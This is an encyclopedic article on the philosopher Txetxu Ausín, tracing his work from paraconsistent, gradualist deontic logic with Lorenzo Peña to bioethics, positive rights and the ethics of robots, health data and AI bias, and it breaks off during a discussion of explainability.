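# Txetxu Ausín: from the logic of legal norms to the ethics of robots and AI

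## Doctorate in the Basque Country and the logic of norms with Lorenzo Peña

Txetxu Ausín (Francisco José Ausín Díez) is a Basque philosopher who works in applied ethics, the ethical analysis of particular practices such as medicine, government or technology. He is a researcher at the Instituto de Filosofía (IFS) in Madrid, part of Spain's national research council, the Consejo Superior de Investigaciones Científicas (CSIC). He has held a permanent post there since 2007 and was the institute's director by February 2026. The institute dates its creation to 1986 and lists fields from the history of thought and the philosophy of law to applied ethics and the study of science and technology. Ausín's recent work deals with public ethics, bioethics, robots and AI, but he started out in deontic logic, the study of valid inference with statements of duty, prohibition and permission.

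In his curriculum vitae, Ausín (2020) lists a doctorate from the University of the Basque Country, completed in 2000 in the programme in logic and philosophy of science, with the university's extraordinary prize. His thesis, *Entre la lógica y el derecho: Paradojas y conflictos normativos* (Between Logic and Law: Paradoxes and Normative Conflicts), was on the philosophy of law. He then received a postdoctoral grant from the Basque Government's department of education, universities and research, and in 2000 he was already giving the IFS as his affiliation in articles.

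His co-author there was Lorenzo Peña, a logician and metaphysician with a doctorate in philosophy from Liège and, from 2015, a second doctorate, in law, from the Autonomous University of Madrid. Peña had built a logic in which truth comes in degrees, and by 1993, seven years before the thesis, he and Ausín were publishing on how to apply it to norms.

### The closure rule and its paradoxes

Standard deontic logic is modeled on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. It replaces "necessary" with "obligatory" (O) and "possible" with "licit", meaning permitted (P). Because people break their duties, it also replaces the axiom "if A is necessary, then A" with "if A is obligatory, then A is licit". The usual interpretation uses ideal worlds, in which everyone does everything they should. A is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and licit if it is true in at least one.

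The closure rule follows directly. If A entails B, every world that contains A also contains B. So if there is a duty to do A, every ideal world contains both A and B, and there is also a duty to do B.

Under closure, a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever that act entails, and this has odd results. Any statement A entails "A or B", so "you post the letter" entails "you post the letter or burn it". A duty to post the letter therefore yields a duty to post it or burn it, which a person can fulfil by burning it. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised this puzzle in 1941. In *Paraconsistent Deontic Logic with Enforceable Rights*, Ausín and Peña (2000) add a stranger case. Nobody can square the circle, so "he does not square the circle" follows from any statement, including "he does not commit murder". By closure, a ban on murder therefore yields a ban on squaring the circle.

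The more troubling paradoxes concern duties that arise after a wrong. In *La deducción normativa*, a 2000 article in the journal *Doxa*, Ausín and Peña trace most of them to one pattern, which they call the paradox of the lesser evil. Law and morality both require someone who acts wrongly to at least do the lesser evil. A murderer, for example, should kill without cruelty. But killing without cruelty is still killing, so by closure the murderer ought to kill. Ausín and Peña attribute this to the ideal-world picture, which has no place for duties that exist only because the actual world has fallen short. The laws of war are an obvious example, since they bind states even if those states had no right to go to war.

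The other half of the thesis title, normative conflicts, concerns legal systems whose norms contradict each other. In the standard system, a duty to do A and a duty not to do A combine into a duty to do A-and-not-A. A contradiction classically entails everything, so by closure everything becomes obligatory. Yet courts reason sensibly with inconsistent codes, so at least one of these steps must be rejected. One popular remedy is non-monotonic logic, in which new information can restore consistency by withdrawing an earlier conclusion. Ausín criticised this approach in a separate article in 2000, and he and Peña object that it removes conflicts when it should account for them. They point out that when a judge prefers one of two conflicting norms, the other keeps some force and may prevail in the next similar case.

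*Entre la lógica y el derecho* (Ausín, 2005) takes its title from the thesis and was the first book in the "Studia" line of Plaza y Valdés's series Theoria cum Praxis. It deals with the paradoxes and the conflicts together and defends the premise behind both discussions that norms stand in logical relations, so one can negate them, combine them and draw consequences from them much as one does with statements.

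### Degrees of duty

Ausín and Peña's alternative to the standard system starts from a principle of justice they take from Leibniz, that similar cases deserve similar treatment. Most legally relevant features vary gradually, but the law draws sharp lines. In one of their examples, an abortion is perfectly lawful on the ninetieth day and a crime the day after. If duty and licitness come in degrees, two nearly identical acts can have nearly identical legal standing. This view, gradualism, also means that an act can be both licit and illicit to some degree.

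Stating that without absurdity requires two kinds of negation. Simple negation, "not" (N), allows what it denies to be partly true, whereas strong negation, "not at all" (¬), rules out any truth in it. The logic is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not entail every statement, but this holds only for the simple "not". A contradiction with "not at all" remains wholly unacceptable. The part of the system that uses only strong negation is exactly classical logic, so gradualism adds to classical logic without removing any of it. The arrow compares degrees, with p → q meaning "to the extent that p, q".

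These are the main deontic principles of the 2000 paper, with H standing for "entirely":

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's postulate | Op → Pp | A duty is always also a right |
| Causal closure | if p causes q: Pp → Pq | An act that causes a forbidden result is itself forbidden |
| Ensuant obligation | if p forces Nq: Pq → ONp | Nobody may forcibly stop another person from exercising a right |
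| Aggregative permission | Pp ∧ Pq → P(p ∧ q) | Two licit acts are licit together |
| Deontic determination | O∃xp → ∃xOp | A duty that something or other be so is a duty about some particular thing |
| Disjunctive syllogism | ¬p ∧ O(p ∨ q) → Oq (likewise for P) | When one option is wholly gone, the other binds |
| Mildness | OHp → HOp; PHp → HPp | A duty (or right) to do something completely is a complete duty (or right) |

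Causal closure replaces logical closure, which worked badly. An act matters for what it causes, but the rule is limited because the effects of a duty need not be duties. *La deducción normativa* gives an example in a first-person footnote, evidently by Ausín. As a student, he had a duty to attend lectures in the old, unheated buildings of the Zorroaga faculty, and doing so gave him permanent flu, but catching flu was not part of the duty.

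Some of the axioms are contentious. One objection to aggregative permission is that Pedro may marry María and may marry Lola but may not marry both. Ausín and Peña answer that Pedro has neither right unconditionally, since he may marry one only in so far as he marries nobody else. That is a fair answer, but it leaves few rights unconditional. Restated for duties, the same axiom means that anyone with a duty to do A or B has either a duty to do A or a duty to do B. This looks wrong for much the same reason they give for rejecting the parallel claim about permissions. They argue that a worker entitled to compensation or to keep his job is not yet entitled to either one in particular. It is hard to see why an employer who has to provide one or the other should already have a duty to provide one in particular.

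Ausín and Peña acknowledge that they have no ideal-world model from which the axioms follow, and they leave open whether a simple one exists. Their method is closer to induction. They collect inferences that lawyers actually make, propose rules, and discard the rules that clash with practice.

### The right to a dwelling

The purpose of the axioms is clearest with positive rights, which are rights to be provided with something, such as housing or medical care. The content of a right to a dwelling is existential, meaning that there must be some dwelling to which the person has access, but not any particular one. In *Quantificational Entitlements and Relevantoid Deontic Logic*, Peña and Ausín (1995) had already dropped most of the standard axioms to handle statements of this form.

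The argument in the 2000 paper starts from the supposition that John is entitled to have some dwelling or other. Barring him from every dwelling would force him to have none. Ensuant obligation therefore requires that there be some dwelling from which he is not barred, and it follows by deontic determination that there is a particular dwelling from which nobody may bar him. If all dwellings but one are completely closed to him, it follows by disjunctive syllogism that the remaining one is that dwelling, and John has a legitimate claim to it.

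That dwelling may well have an owner, who is entitled to lock John out. A partial conflict would be tolerable in this logic, with each side holding its right to some degree. But the law typically entitles owners to exclude others *completely*, and under the principle of mildness, a right to exclude completely is a right held to the full degree, which leaves no room for any duty to let John in. Ausín and Peña conclude that a legal system which grants both rights, while leaving some people with nowhere to go, violates mildness and puts its subjects in a "stark dilemma". They do not say which right prevails. They hold legislators responsible for preventing the situation, and in a footnote they defend squatting in empty buildings kept for speculation.

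The result is weaker than the phrase "enforceable rights" suggests. Each step holds only to the extent that John has the initial right, and the logic provides no way to measure that extent. The step to a particular dwelling also relies on deontic determination, which generalises the doubtful axiom about "A or B" duties. Still, showing line by line how a right that specifies no particular object can come to apply to one is a real gain.

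### From facts to duties

Ausín and Peña (2012) give the fullest later statement of the programme in *Soft Deontic Logic*. They reject three assumptions of the standard approach: that "licit" means "possible without breaking the rules"; that what actually happens does not affect what people must do; and that nothing lies between absolute truth and complete falsehood (bivalence). They counter the separation of facts from norms with the implantation principle. If A is the case, then a duty to do B-if-A implies a duty to do B, and the same goes for permissions.

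Standard deontic logic does not let us derive a duty from a conditional obligation just because its condition is met. Suppose that a woman is destitute (d) and that it is obligatory that, if she is destitute, someone helps her, O(d ⊃ h). In the standard system, a duty to help her follows only if her destitution is itself obligatory, which it is not. The system treats as obligatory only what holds in all ideal worlds. In those worlds she has enough to live on, so the conditional is true even if no one helps her. Her actual poverty therefore creates no duty to help her.

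In their system, Ausín and Peña define "if d, then h" as "either not d at all, or h". The premise therefore means that it is obligatory that either she is not destitute at all or someone helps her. She is destitute, so the first option is completely false, and disjunctive syllogism gives Oh, meaning that someone must help her.

*Arguing From Facts To Duties (And Conversely)* (2002), a conference paper from the same collaboration, illustrates the point with Sheila, who has harmed Ann and ought to compensate her. It also considers an easier repair, writing the norm as "if Sheila harms Ann, then it is obligatory that she compensate her", so that the duty follows by ordinary modus ponens. The paper objects that a legislator who enacted this would be stating a conditional fact without commanding anything. This wording also hides one way of obeying, since Sheila could have complied by never harming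 Ann.

Accepting the implantation principle means accepting "ought implies can" only in a qualified form, because people can make a promise and then, through their own choices, make it impossible to keep. The principle also conflicts somewhat with gradualism. Under the definitions of 2000, the duty to help is at least as strong as the conditional norm as soon as the woman is destitute to any degree. A tiny change in her circumstances can thus trigger the whole duty, which is the kind of leap that the principle of proportionality in *Soft Deontic Logic* is meant to exclude. A drafter could avoid this by writing degrees into the norm itself ("to the extent that she is destitute, she gets help"), but then the proportionality would come from the drafting rather than from the implantation principle.

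### Moreso's criticism

The most detailed criticism came from José Juan Moreso, a legal philosopher at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. His *Acerca de la Logica Iuris de Lorenzo Peña* (2018) reviews *Visión lógica del derecho* (2017), which Peña wrote alone. Some of Moreso's objections, such as those to Peña's strict separation of law from morality, concern only Peña. But he cites the joint 2012 chapter as a presentation of the logic behind the book, and much of what he says about that logic also applies to Ausín's work.

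Moreso's general complaint is that giving up classical logic is too drastic, because one can keep it and add a filter for relevance. "Post the letter or burn it" does follow from "post the letter", but "burn it" could be replaced by anything without spoiling the inference, and such a conclusion cannot justify an action. Vague terms can be handled by asking whether a statement is true on every admissible way of making them precise. Moreso adds that fuzzy logics lose the law that either p or not-p, but the system of 2000 keeps this law for both negations. His proposal about relevance is stronger, and Peña (2018) does not address it in his reply in *El bien común, esencia y función del Derecho*. However, a filter can only remove unwanted conclusions, so it cannot supply the missing duty to help the destitute woman.

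Moreso and Peña do engage with each other on conditional norms. Moreso asks why we shouldn't use "if A, then B is obligatory" from the start, if "it is obligatory that B-if-A" implies it. Peña answers with France's former wealth tax, which for simplicity he treats as falling on fortunes above a million euros. If everyone in France with money in tax havens happened to be that rich, each of them would owe the tax, yet French law would contain no norm that taxes people for having money in tax havens. The second form therefore doesn't distinguish a norm from a coincidence. Peña's answer seems right, and it directly supports the joint papers.

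Moreso raises another objection to the second form, which also applies to the joint system. In his example, he tells his daughter to wear a coat if she goes out, but her mother then lets her go out without one. She now has no duty to wear the coat, so by modus tollens she does not go out, which is absurd. The 2002 paper endorses inferences of this form. For example, if David must pay a tax when he imports dangerous goods, and he has no duty to pay it, then he has not imported any. This inference is sound if the rule has no exceptions. In the coat example, a gradualist would presumably have to say that the mother's permission weakens the duty without cancelling it.

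Moreso also defends simplification, the rule that a duty to do A and B includes a duty to do B. Ausín and Peña had rejected it with the example of a firm hired to deliver a new piano and remove the old one. The firm surely may not just remove the old one. Moreso answers a similar example of Peña's by saying that the order tacitly describes the second task in terms of the first, so a professor told to mark exams and hand in the marks has to hand in genuine marks. Peña's counterexample is an employee who must back up the day's data and switch off the computer. If he has skipped the backup, he had better leave the computer on so that a colleague can do the backup in the morning. Moreso's answer fits this case poorly, since switching off a computer is the same act whether or not anyone has saved the data.

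The most serious objection to Peña's view is triviality. Peña holds that a norm becomes true when a legislator enacts it. Moreso argues that, since an authority can utter any sentence, every norm then comes out true, including contradictory ones. The joint paper of 2000 faces the same objection, because it counts as obligatory whatever the authorities have commanded and not repealed. Peña replies that contradictory enactments make everything obligatory only in a logic with closure, which neither his logic nor the joint system has. Without closure, a legislator would have to enact the duties one at a time to make every act obligatory, and no human legislator could finish.

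## From legal logic to applied ethics at the CSIC, 2007 to 2017

Ausín joined the permanent staff of the IFS in 2007 as a *Científico Titular*, or tenured research fellow. His group there, JuriLog (Grupo de Estudios Lógico-Jurídicos), studied logic and law. It had begun with just him and Peña, and Peña remained its driving force. But *Sobre los autores* (2010), the contributor notes in the CSIC journal *Arbor*, listed applied ethics first among Ausín's interests, ahead of human rights and the logic of norms. By then he also ran the CSIC's side of an applied ethics unit shared with the University of Salamanca.

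He still held his original rank in May 2020. He was later promoted to the next rank, *Investigador Científico*, which appears in a biography from 2025 or later by Globernance, an institute for democratic governance where he is a collaborator.

### Degrees in medicine

Ausín applied gradualism to medical ethics in "A Fuzzy-Logic Approach to Bioethics", his chapter in Seising and Tabacchi's *Fuzziness and Medicine* (2013). The volume is a companion to a handbook by Kazem Sadegh-Zadeh, a physician and philosopher who treats health and illness as matters of degree. Ausín argues that almost everything disputed in bioethics, including life, death and personhood, lacks sharp boundaries. In his view, all-or-nothing terms describe these things inaccurately and lead law and ethics to treat nearly identical cases in opposite ways.

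His main example is euthanasia. Medical ethics commonly forbids killing a patient but allows letting one die. Ausín accepts that these differ, and borrows the philosopher Philippa Foot's example that failing to help starving people is not the same as sending them poisoned food. But he thinks the difference is a matter of degree. Omissions have consequences, and the law punishes some of them, such as medical negligence. Doctors who withdraw a breathing tube sometimes already assume that death would benefit the patient. The other relevant features of a case also vary by degree, such as how much pain the patient is in and how much good a treatment could still do.

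The norms that depend on these facts therefore also come in degrees. Ausín quotes Sadegh-Zadeh's rule that if a circumstance makes an act obligatory to degree *r*, the act is also non-obligatory to degree 1 − *r*. For example, if treating a patient is obligatory to degree 0.7, it is also non-obligatory to degree 0.3. Neither Ausín nor Sadegh-Zadeh explains how to arrive at a figure such as 0.7.

The companion article, *Un enfoque lógico-gradualista para la bioética* (2013), gives examples of conflicting medical norms. Doctors must obtain consent for treatment, but in an emergency they may treat an unconscious patient, presuming that the patient will agree later. When organs are scarce, there is a duty to give a patient a needed transplant, but also permission not to if the patient has very little time to live. Ausín holds that the overridden norm keeps some of its force, as it does when laws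 conflict.

A doctor, however, either gives the injection or does not, so matters of degree eventually have to be settled by a yes-or-no decision. Ausín's answer to this problem mainly concerns the law. He wants judges to have more discretion, as they do in the common law, and legislators to soften abrupt cut-offs so that legal treatment changes gradually with the facts. He complains that bioethics has instead adopted rigid legal categories for the sake of a supposed gain in certainty. His position gives certainty too little weight, because graduated treatment helps a judge after the event, but a doctor needs to know beforehand whether giving the injection is a crime.

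Personhood is a harder case for him. Ausín rejects the definition that counts every member of the human species as a person, because it puts embryos on the same level as beings with desires and feelings. He also rejects Locke's definition, which requires reason, memory and self-consciousness, because it excludes children and some disabled people. He instead treats personhood as a matter of degree. But if the degrees follow Locke's criteria, the people he wants to include are persons to a lesser degree than everyone else, and Ausín does not explain in the chapter why their rights should not also be weaker.

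Gradualism might also seem to encourage slippery slopes, since it removes the obvious places to stop. Opponents of euthanasia argue, for instance, that allowing it on request will lead by small steps to killing people who never asked to die. Ausín treats such arguments as presumptions, which carry some weight and become fallacious only when presented as conclusive. He likens them to the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should act to prevent serious harm even before it is certain, and warns that this principle can spread a culture of fear. The chapter came out of a research project on the limits of that principle.

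### Duties across borders

Ausín and Peña had used positive rights as a test for logic in their joint work. In 2006 they published *Los derechos positivos*, a volume on just claims to actions and services. Ausín then took up the subject on a global scale in *El derecho a comer* (2010), where he treats food as a global public good. He argues that there is a universal human right to food and drink because everyone needs them and going without does obvious and objective harm. He attributes famine to structural causes, including international trade and financial policies.

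His chapter "Positive Rights and Globalization of Duties" (2013) is about the duties that go with such rights. It appears in the part on global economic justice in *Spheres of Global Justice*, a collection edited by Merle and others on the effects of globalisation and the obligations that arise from them.

The problem is who owes what to whom. If I have a right not to be assaulted, everyone owes me the same thing, and they can all comply at once by leaving me alone. A right to food is different, because somebody has to supply the food and it isn't clear from the right alone who that is.

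Ausín's account of famine partly answers this. If trade rules help to cause hunger, the governments that write them are doing harm and have a duty at least to change them. This fits the principle in his earlier logic that an act is forbidden if it causes a forbidden result. But the argument covers only the hunger those governments cause. If a drought causes the famine, a distant country has a duty to help only if need itself creates duties for those who can meet it. That premise is much more demanding, and Ausín seems committed to it because he calls food a universal right.

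### Harm by omission

According to his curriculum vitae, Ausín led a project on harm by omission between 2015 and 2018, with €60,500 from Spain's Ministry of Economy and Competitiveness. The project was called KONTUZ!, Basque for "careful!". Criminal law already recognises commission by omission. If someone with a special duty to prevent a result lets it happen, the law treats them as having caused it. The project studied when, more generally, a failure to act makes someone causally responsible.

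Everyone is failing to do countless things at any moment, and most of these omissions cannot sensibly count as causes. For Ausín, an omission matters when a society's values and rules gave people reason to expect the act, and when its absence causes or enables harm. He calls this "undue inaction". Gradualism applies here too, since causation, expectation and responsibility can all vary in degree.

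Triviño, Rodríguez-Arias and Ausín (2016), in *Exclusion from Healthcare in Spain*, apply the idea to a 2012 law. Spain's public health system had provided universal coverage for almost thirty years when the law denied ordinary care to undocumented adult migrants. It made exceptions for pregnant women, children and emergencies, but these exceptions often failed in practice. In the region of Valencia alone, observers counted 1,252 illegal refusals of care by 2015. Elsewhere, patients with curable diseases such as tuberculosis were reportedly neglected, and a few died. Undocumented migrants could still donate organs but could not legally receive them.

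Triviño and her co-authors also dispute the financial case for the law. Ana Mato, the health minister at the time, had put the cost of care for undocumented migrants at €500 million, but Triviño and her co-authors argue that excluding them produced no significant savings. They cite prices in Madrid, where an emergency visit cost €180 and a primary care consultation €39, or €57 with tests. At those prices, one extra emergency visit cancels the saving from four or five basic consultations. This comparison makes their claim plausible, but establishing it would require figures for how many people ended up in emergency rooms.

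It is not obvious that this was an omission, because passing a law is an act and the state withdrew care that it had been providing. But patients experienced a failure to treat, which counts as undue only if somebody still had a duty to treat them. The government could reply that the law had just abolished that duty. The chapter's argument therefore depends on a duty that a statute cannot cancel, which it bases on the human right to healthcare. Doctors also have a duty under the Spanish medical code of ethics, which requires them to put the patient's health before any other convenience.

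Many health professionals refused to comply with the law. The chapter defends them as conscientious objectors, although objectors in medicine typically decline to provide a treatment because of their personal convictions, whereas these professionals insisted on providing it out of loyalty to their patients. Several regional governments also found legal ways to continue care. This helped patients there but made access depend on where in Spain a person lived, which the chapter counts as a further inequality.

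### Journal, books and the applied ethics group

Ausín founded *Dilemata*, an electronic journal of applied ethics with an accompanying web portal. Both were running by autumn 2010, when he edited them and the portal had a section on human development and global justice. The journal also covers bioethics. According to a publication list from the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, issue 28 (2018) opened with a piece on surrogacy by Ausín and Rosana Triviño, the lead author of the healthcare chapter. Ausín was still directing *Dilemata* in May 2020, but the later Globernance biography lists him only as its founder.

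His edited books cover the same mix of interests. He and Peña edited *Conceptos y valores constitucionales* (2016), on constitutional concepts and values, and he and Triviño edited *Hacer o no hacer* (2018), on responsibility for actions and omissions. The second book opens with a chapter by Ausín, David Rodríguez-Arias and Peña on the fuzzy borders between doing something, not doing it, letting it happen and making it easier. The chapter applies Ausín and Peña's earlier work on degrees to the new subject.

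In 2013 Ausín was still signing his articles as a member of JuriLog. By May 2020 he was leading the Grupo de Ética Aplicada (GEA), the IFS's applied ethics group. An earlier version of the CSIC's *Applied Ethics Group (GEA)* page names him as head of a group of five. The current version names Sara Degli Esposti as head and Ausín as one of fourteen other members.

GEA does research, offers training, and writes reports and codes of conduct. It advises public institutions, charities and companies on the ethics of their activities, and tries to connect work in applied ethics across Spain. Its four priority areas are public ethics and the quality of government; the ethics of AI, robots and data; the ethics of social and global crises, including health, care and disability; and the use of experiments and other empirical methods in philosophy.

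The work on care and public ethics continues what Ausín was doing in these years. The use of experiments is a change of method from his early work, which tested principles against lawyers' reasoning.

### The OECD report on new forms of data

Ausín took an early step towards digital technology as the only member from Spain in an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The group worked for two years and published its results as the OECD report *Research Ethics and New Forms of Data for Social and Economic Research* (2016). A smaller team from South Africa, Norway, the United States and the United Kingdom drafted the final version, which all the members endorsed. No particular passage can be attributed to Ausín.

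The report is about tax records, supermarket loyalty card data, internet searches, mobile phone locations and other data that social scientists can use but that was usually collected for another purpose. Research ethics traditionally relies on informed consent, in which people learn what a study is for and then agree to take part. This works badly if nobody had thought of the data's most valuable use when it was collected.

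The group sets out eight basic rules and thirteen recommendations. By default, nobody should collect, process or share personal data without informed consent. If getting consent is impossible or would severely damage the findings, an independent ethics review body should weigh the risks against the benefits. If it approves the project, it should make sure the public can find out about the research and why consent was not practicable, and set conditions that make it harder to identify anyone.

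Low risk alone does not justify skipping consent, because keeping people safe is not the same as respecting their choices. Deleting names is not enough either, since someone may be able to identify people by matching datasets. The group therefore recommends sharing good practice on secure settings for data access and doing more research on statistical methods that protect privacy. It also asks researchers to disclose when personal data behind their results were bought or sold for profit, and encourages funders to try public deliberation.

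These rules are sensible, but the exception to consent relies heavily on the review bodies. The report describes these bodies as working on an "honour" system, in which their independence may depend on the support of their own institutions. The OECD also acknowledges that the recommendations cost money and will be easier to apply in countries that already have such bodies. The recommendations are meant for companies as well as universities, but they are only advisory. In the United States, for example, the federal rules on research with human subjects did not require review of a study funded entirely by a company.

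## Research on robots, neurotechnology and AI from 2018

Ausín came to robotics and neurotechnology through engineering projects that needed ethicists. From 2018 he was a team member in INBOTS and EXTEND, two EU projects, each with a budget of almost €3 million. According to his curriculum vitae, the engineer José Luis Pons led both.

INBOTS (Inclusive Robotics for a Better Society) was about robots that work close to people, such as surgical robots and exoskeletons. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aimed to get engineers, businesses, experts in ethics and law, policymakers and the public to talk to each other. One part of the project dealt with the legal, ethical and socio-economic obstacles to the use of robots. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project's last two years, to June 2021, lists its results as publications, debates at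 conferences and webinars, and a white paper.

Engineers on the EXTEND project (Bidirectional Hyper-Connected Neural System) developed electronic implants thin enough to inject into a muscle, where they record the muscle's activity and stimulate it. The aim was to control tremor in people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, and to help people with spinal cord injuries use wearable robots. The project also studied the non-technological barriers to such implants, their risks, and policy on human enhancement, and prepared a documentary. Ausín's curriculum vitae lists 2018 as the year EXTEND ended, and the Instituto Cajal, the CSIC's neuroscience institute, gives December 2021. But the official account, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, covers work up to 30 June 2022.

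Ausín usually published with the same five colleagues: Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, Mario Toboso, Manuel Aparicio, Daniel López and Ricardo Morte. CORDIS lists four chapters by the six of them from the 2018 INBOTS conference in Pisa among EXTEND's publications, each with a different lead author. The Universidad de Granada lists three short chapters that Ausín co-wrote for the 2021 conference. They are on interactive robots and children's human rights, "neuro-rights" for people who interact with machines, and legal protection for the autonomy of people with disabilities.

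BIODAT was much smaller, with €39,000 for the three years from April 2019. It was a University of Murcia project on the ethics and law of digital health data, a subject close to that of the OECD report.

### A survey on brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns signals recorded from the brain into commands for a device such as a wheelchair or a robotic arm. Rehabilitation professionals will often decide whether to recommend such an interface. In *Attitudes about Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) technology among Spanish rehabilitation professionals* (2021), Monasterio Astobiza, Rodríguez Arias-Vailhen and colleagues, including Ausín, asked these professionals what they thought of the technology.

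They recruited rehabilitation doctors, physiotherapists and speech therapists through professional associations. Fifteen people completed a 95-question online questionnaire, and three of them then gave in-depth interviews. Eleven of the fifteen (73%, although the body of the article gives 76%) strongly or somewhat accepted the use of these interfaces in rehabilitation. But the interviewees were reluctant to use the technology in their daily practice.

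Monasterio Astobiza and colleagues attribute this reluctance to the inertia of existing attitudes and recommend educational programmes. The interviews only partly support this view. The interviewees admitted to knowing little about the technology, but they also mentioned that it was still in development and hard for patients to afford, that companies might profit from patients' data, and that a few firms might monopolise the technology. These are reasons for caution, and learning more about the technology could strengthen them.

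Fifteen volunteers cannot show how common such views are in the profession. The researchers also used software to count words in the three transcripts, but this adds little because "technology" and "brain" would be frequent in any conversation on this subject.

### The old, the new and the spurious

Ausín (2021) gives his general view of the field in *¿Por qué ética para la Inteligencia Artificial?* (Why Ethics for Artificial Intelligence?), subtitled "the old, the new and the spurious". He starts from the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that technologies are not neutral. Their design can create forms of power and authority, so ethics has to examine the design as well as any misuse.

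The old part consists of six duties that AI shares with earlier technologies: to minimise harm, maximise benefits, respect autonomy, protect privacy and personal identity, protect the environment and future generations, and promote inclusion and justice. Philosophers of technology have discussed such duties for decades. Ausín thinks they are more pressing for AI because it can transform society deeply, especially when combined with other technologies. He bases them on an ethics of care, which starts from people's vulnerability, but says other moral theories could justify them too.

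Some of the duties reach further than their names suggest. Respect for autonomy includes the labour rights of "ghost workers", who do small tasks in very poor conditions to train algorithms. Privacy includes mental privacy, because some systems can monitor and modify the brain, and Ausín supports new rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity as well. On the environment, he disputes the idea that the digital economy is immaterial. Making a desktop computer takes more than 100 times its own weight in fossil fuels, he writes, whereas for a car or a fridge the ratio is about one to one. Data centres then need huge amounts of energy. The Universidad de Granada also lists a joint article of his from 2024 on AI, health and environmental justice, *May Artificial Intelligence take health and sustainability on a honeymoon?*

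One of the three new elements Ausín identifies is the duty to explain and audit. AI now influences decisions about healthcare, criminal justice and credit, but it is hard to determine how deep learning systems reach their results. He suggests that independent authorities inspect these systems while protecting intellectual property.

The second is the duty to avoid bias, which larger samples do not remove. In one set of training images, men made up 33% of the people cooking. A model trained on these images identified 84% of the cooks as women, exaggerating the imbalance in the data. Predictive policing can be self-fulfilling because officers go where the software predicts crime, arrest more people there, and so reinforce the pattern. People may also trust a machine over their own judgment, as some pilots and doctors have done.

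The last of the new elements is responsibility, which Ausín calls a problem of "many hands" and many connected things. Designers, manufacturers, maintenance services and users all contribute to what a system does, and he says they share responsibility. He adds that artefacts might also have degrees of responsibility, parallel to their degrees of intelligence. This applies his early gradualism to machines, but he does not explain how an artefact could answer for anything. Without an explanation, the idea could give manufacturers an excuse to avoid responsibility.

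The spurious part is about misuses of ethics. By 2019 there were already more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI, which in Ausín's view overlap and cause confusion. A few technologically advanced countries dominate the discussion. Many people treat ethics as a recipe book for using AI well, and so avoid asking what a technology is for. Worst of all, he argues, large technology companies use ethics as an alibi. Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM have put millions of dollars into research on "ethical AI", understood as voluntary good practice in place of legal regulation. This leaves out questions about power, ownership and legitimacy.

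Ausín wants ethicists to be involved from the design stage, with legal regulation to follow. He also wants the public to take part throughout, in line with the EU's policy of responsible research and innovation. In his view, public institutions should educate people about AI. The result would be a new "techno-social" pact between citizens, organisations and states. Another joint publication from 2021, listed by the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, proposes an inclusive and sustainable AI strategy for Europe based on human rights.

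Ausín argues that a new technology becomes an innovation only when a community adopts it, and that the basic condition for adoption is the ethical principles the technology incorporates. His argument for the value of ethics therefore depends heavily on the trust and acceptance it generates.

Ausín's own examples count against the claim that ethics is a condition of adoption. He accuses Facebook of letting advertisers exclude ethnic minorities and target vulnerable young people, and he cites a study in which Google showed women fewer job advertisements. Both companies have enormous numbers of users, so people evidently adopt technologies that fail his ethical tests.

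The argument also fits badly with his complaint about recipe books. If ethics is "basically a question", as he says there, the answer will sometimes be that people should reject a technology. An ethicist whose job is to secure acceptance will find that hard to say, whether a company or a public research programme is paying. Ausín would do better to argue that ethics makes technologies worthy of trust, whether or not people trust them. The doubts of the rehabilitation professionals would then be evidence about whether the technology is good enough, as well as a barrier to its use.

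### Bias in COVID-19 software

Ausín has also worked on medical bias. In *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel et al., 2022), he and nine co-authors reviewed the literature on systems that predict which patients are at most risk and on apps that trace the contacts of infected people.

They searched seven databases for work published between March 2020 and April 2021. They found 1,054 articles, read 134 in full and kept 16, and a manual search added four. Thirteen of these twenty dealt only with contact tracing, three only with triage or risk prediction, and four with both.

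Most of the biases came from how people had collected and managed the data. One study sorted COVID-19 patients into six groups by severity, age and other illnesses. Two groups came from Chinese data and four from Philippine data. The two countries had gathered their records differently, so the groups may have partly reflected the source of the data rather than the disease. Other prediction models came from wealthy hospitals whose patients were unlike the general population. Contact-tracing apps excluded people without smartphones, and their warnings were most useful to people who could afford to stay at home.

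None of the articles specifically addressed gender bias. The clinical studies also paid little attention to the social determinants of health, such as income, housing and work.

The review identifies biases that researchers had noticed but does not measure how biased the systems were. Half of the reviewed articles were themselves narrative reviews. Delgado and colleagues also admit that they had trouble distinguishing AI from other software, and many of the apps they list relied on Bluetooth or GPS to record contacts or locations.

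They find their results consistent with conditions that Ausín and Andreu Martínez had proposed for contact-tracing apps in 2020. Under these conditions, an app should be safe, proportionate to the emergency, voluntary and accessible to everyone, and should protect privacy by replacing names with codes. Such an app works only if most people use it, and too few may do so if it is voluntary. But compulsion may not solve this, because it can lower coverage, according to one of the reviewed articles.

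A 2023 follow-up, *Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems*, argues that software can work well against an epidemic and still be unethical. In it, de Manuel, Delgado and colleagues, again including Ausín, imagine a system that allocates ventilators by life expectancy and quality of life. The system achieves its public health aim but systematically denies ventilators to disabled people.

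Quality of life is easy to reject as a criterion because it treats some people's lives as less worth saving. Short-term survival is harder to reject, since a ventilator does little for a patient who will die within days anyway, and some disabilities reduce the chance of survival. De Manuel and colleagues accept that an unequal result does not by itself prove injustice, and that a moral argument has to show why the inequality is unjustified. Their example would need a separate argument for each criterion.

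They also say that algorithmic injustice differs from other kinds because it multiplies and is hard to trace. Doctors and officials made biased decisions long before AI, so this is more precise than listing bias itself as new.

### Explainability and liver transplants

Hidden bias is one reason to want explainability, the degree to which people can be given reasons for an AI system's output. In *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez et al., 2022), Ausín and five co-authors argue that fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources.

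Their main opponent is Alex John London, who thinks accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors use treatments such as aspirin and lithium without fully understanding how they work, because there is evidence that they do. London would judge medical AI the same way. If tests show that its predictions are accurate, he thinks an explanation is unnecessary and that insisting on one could lead developers to build less accurate systems.

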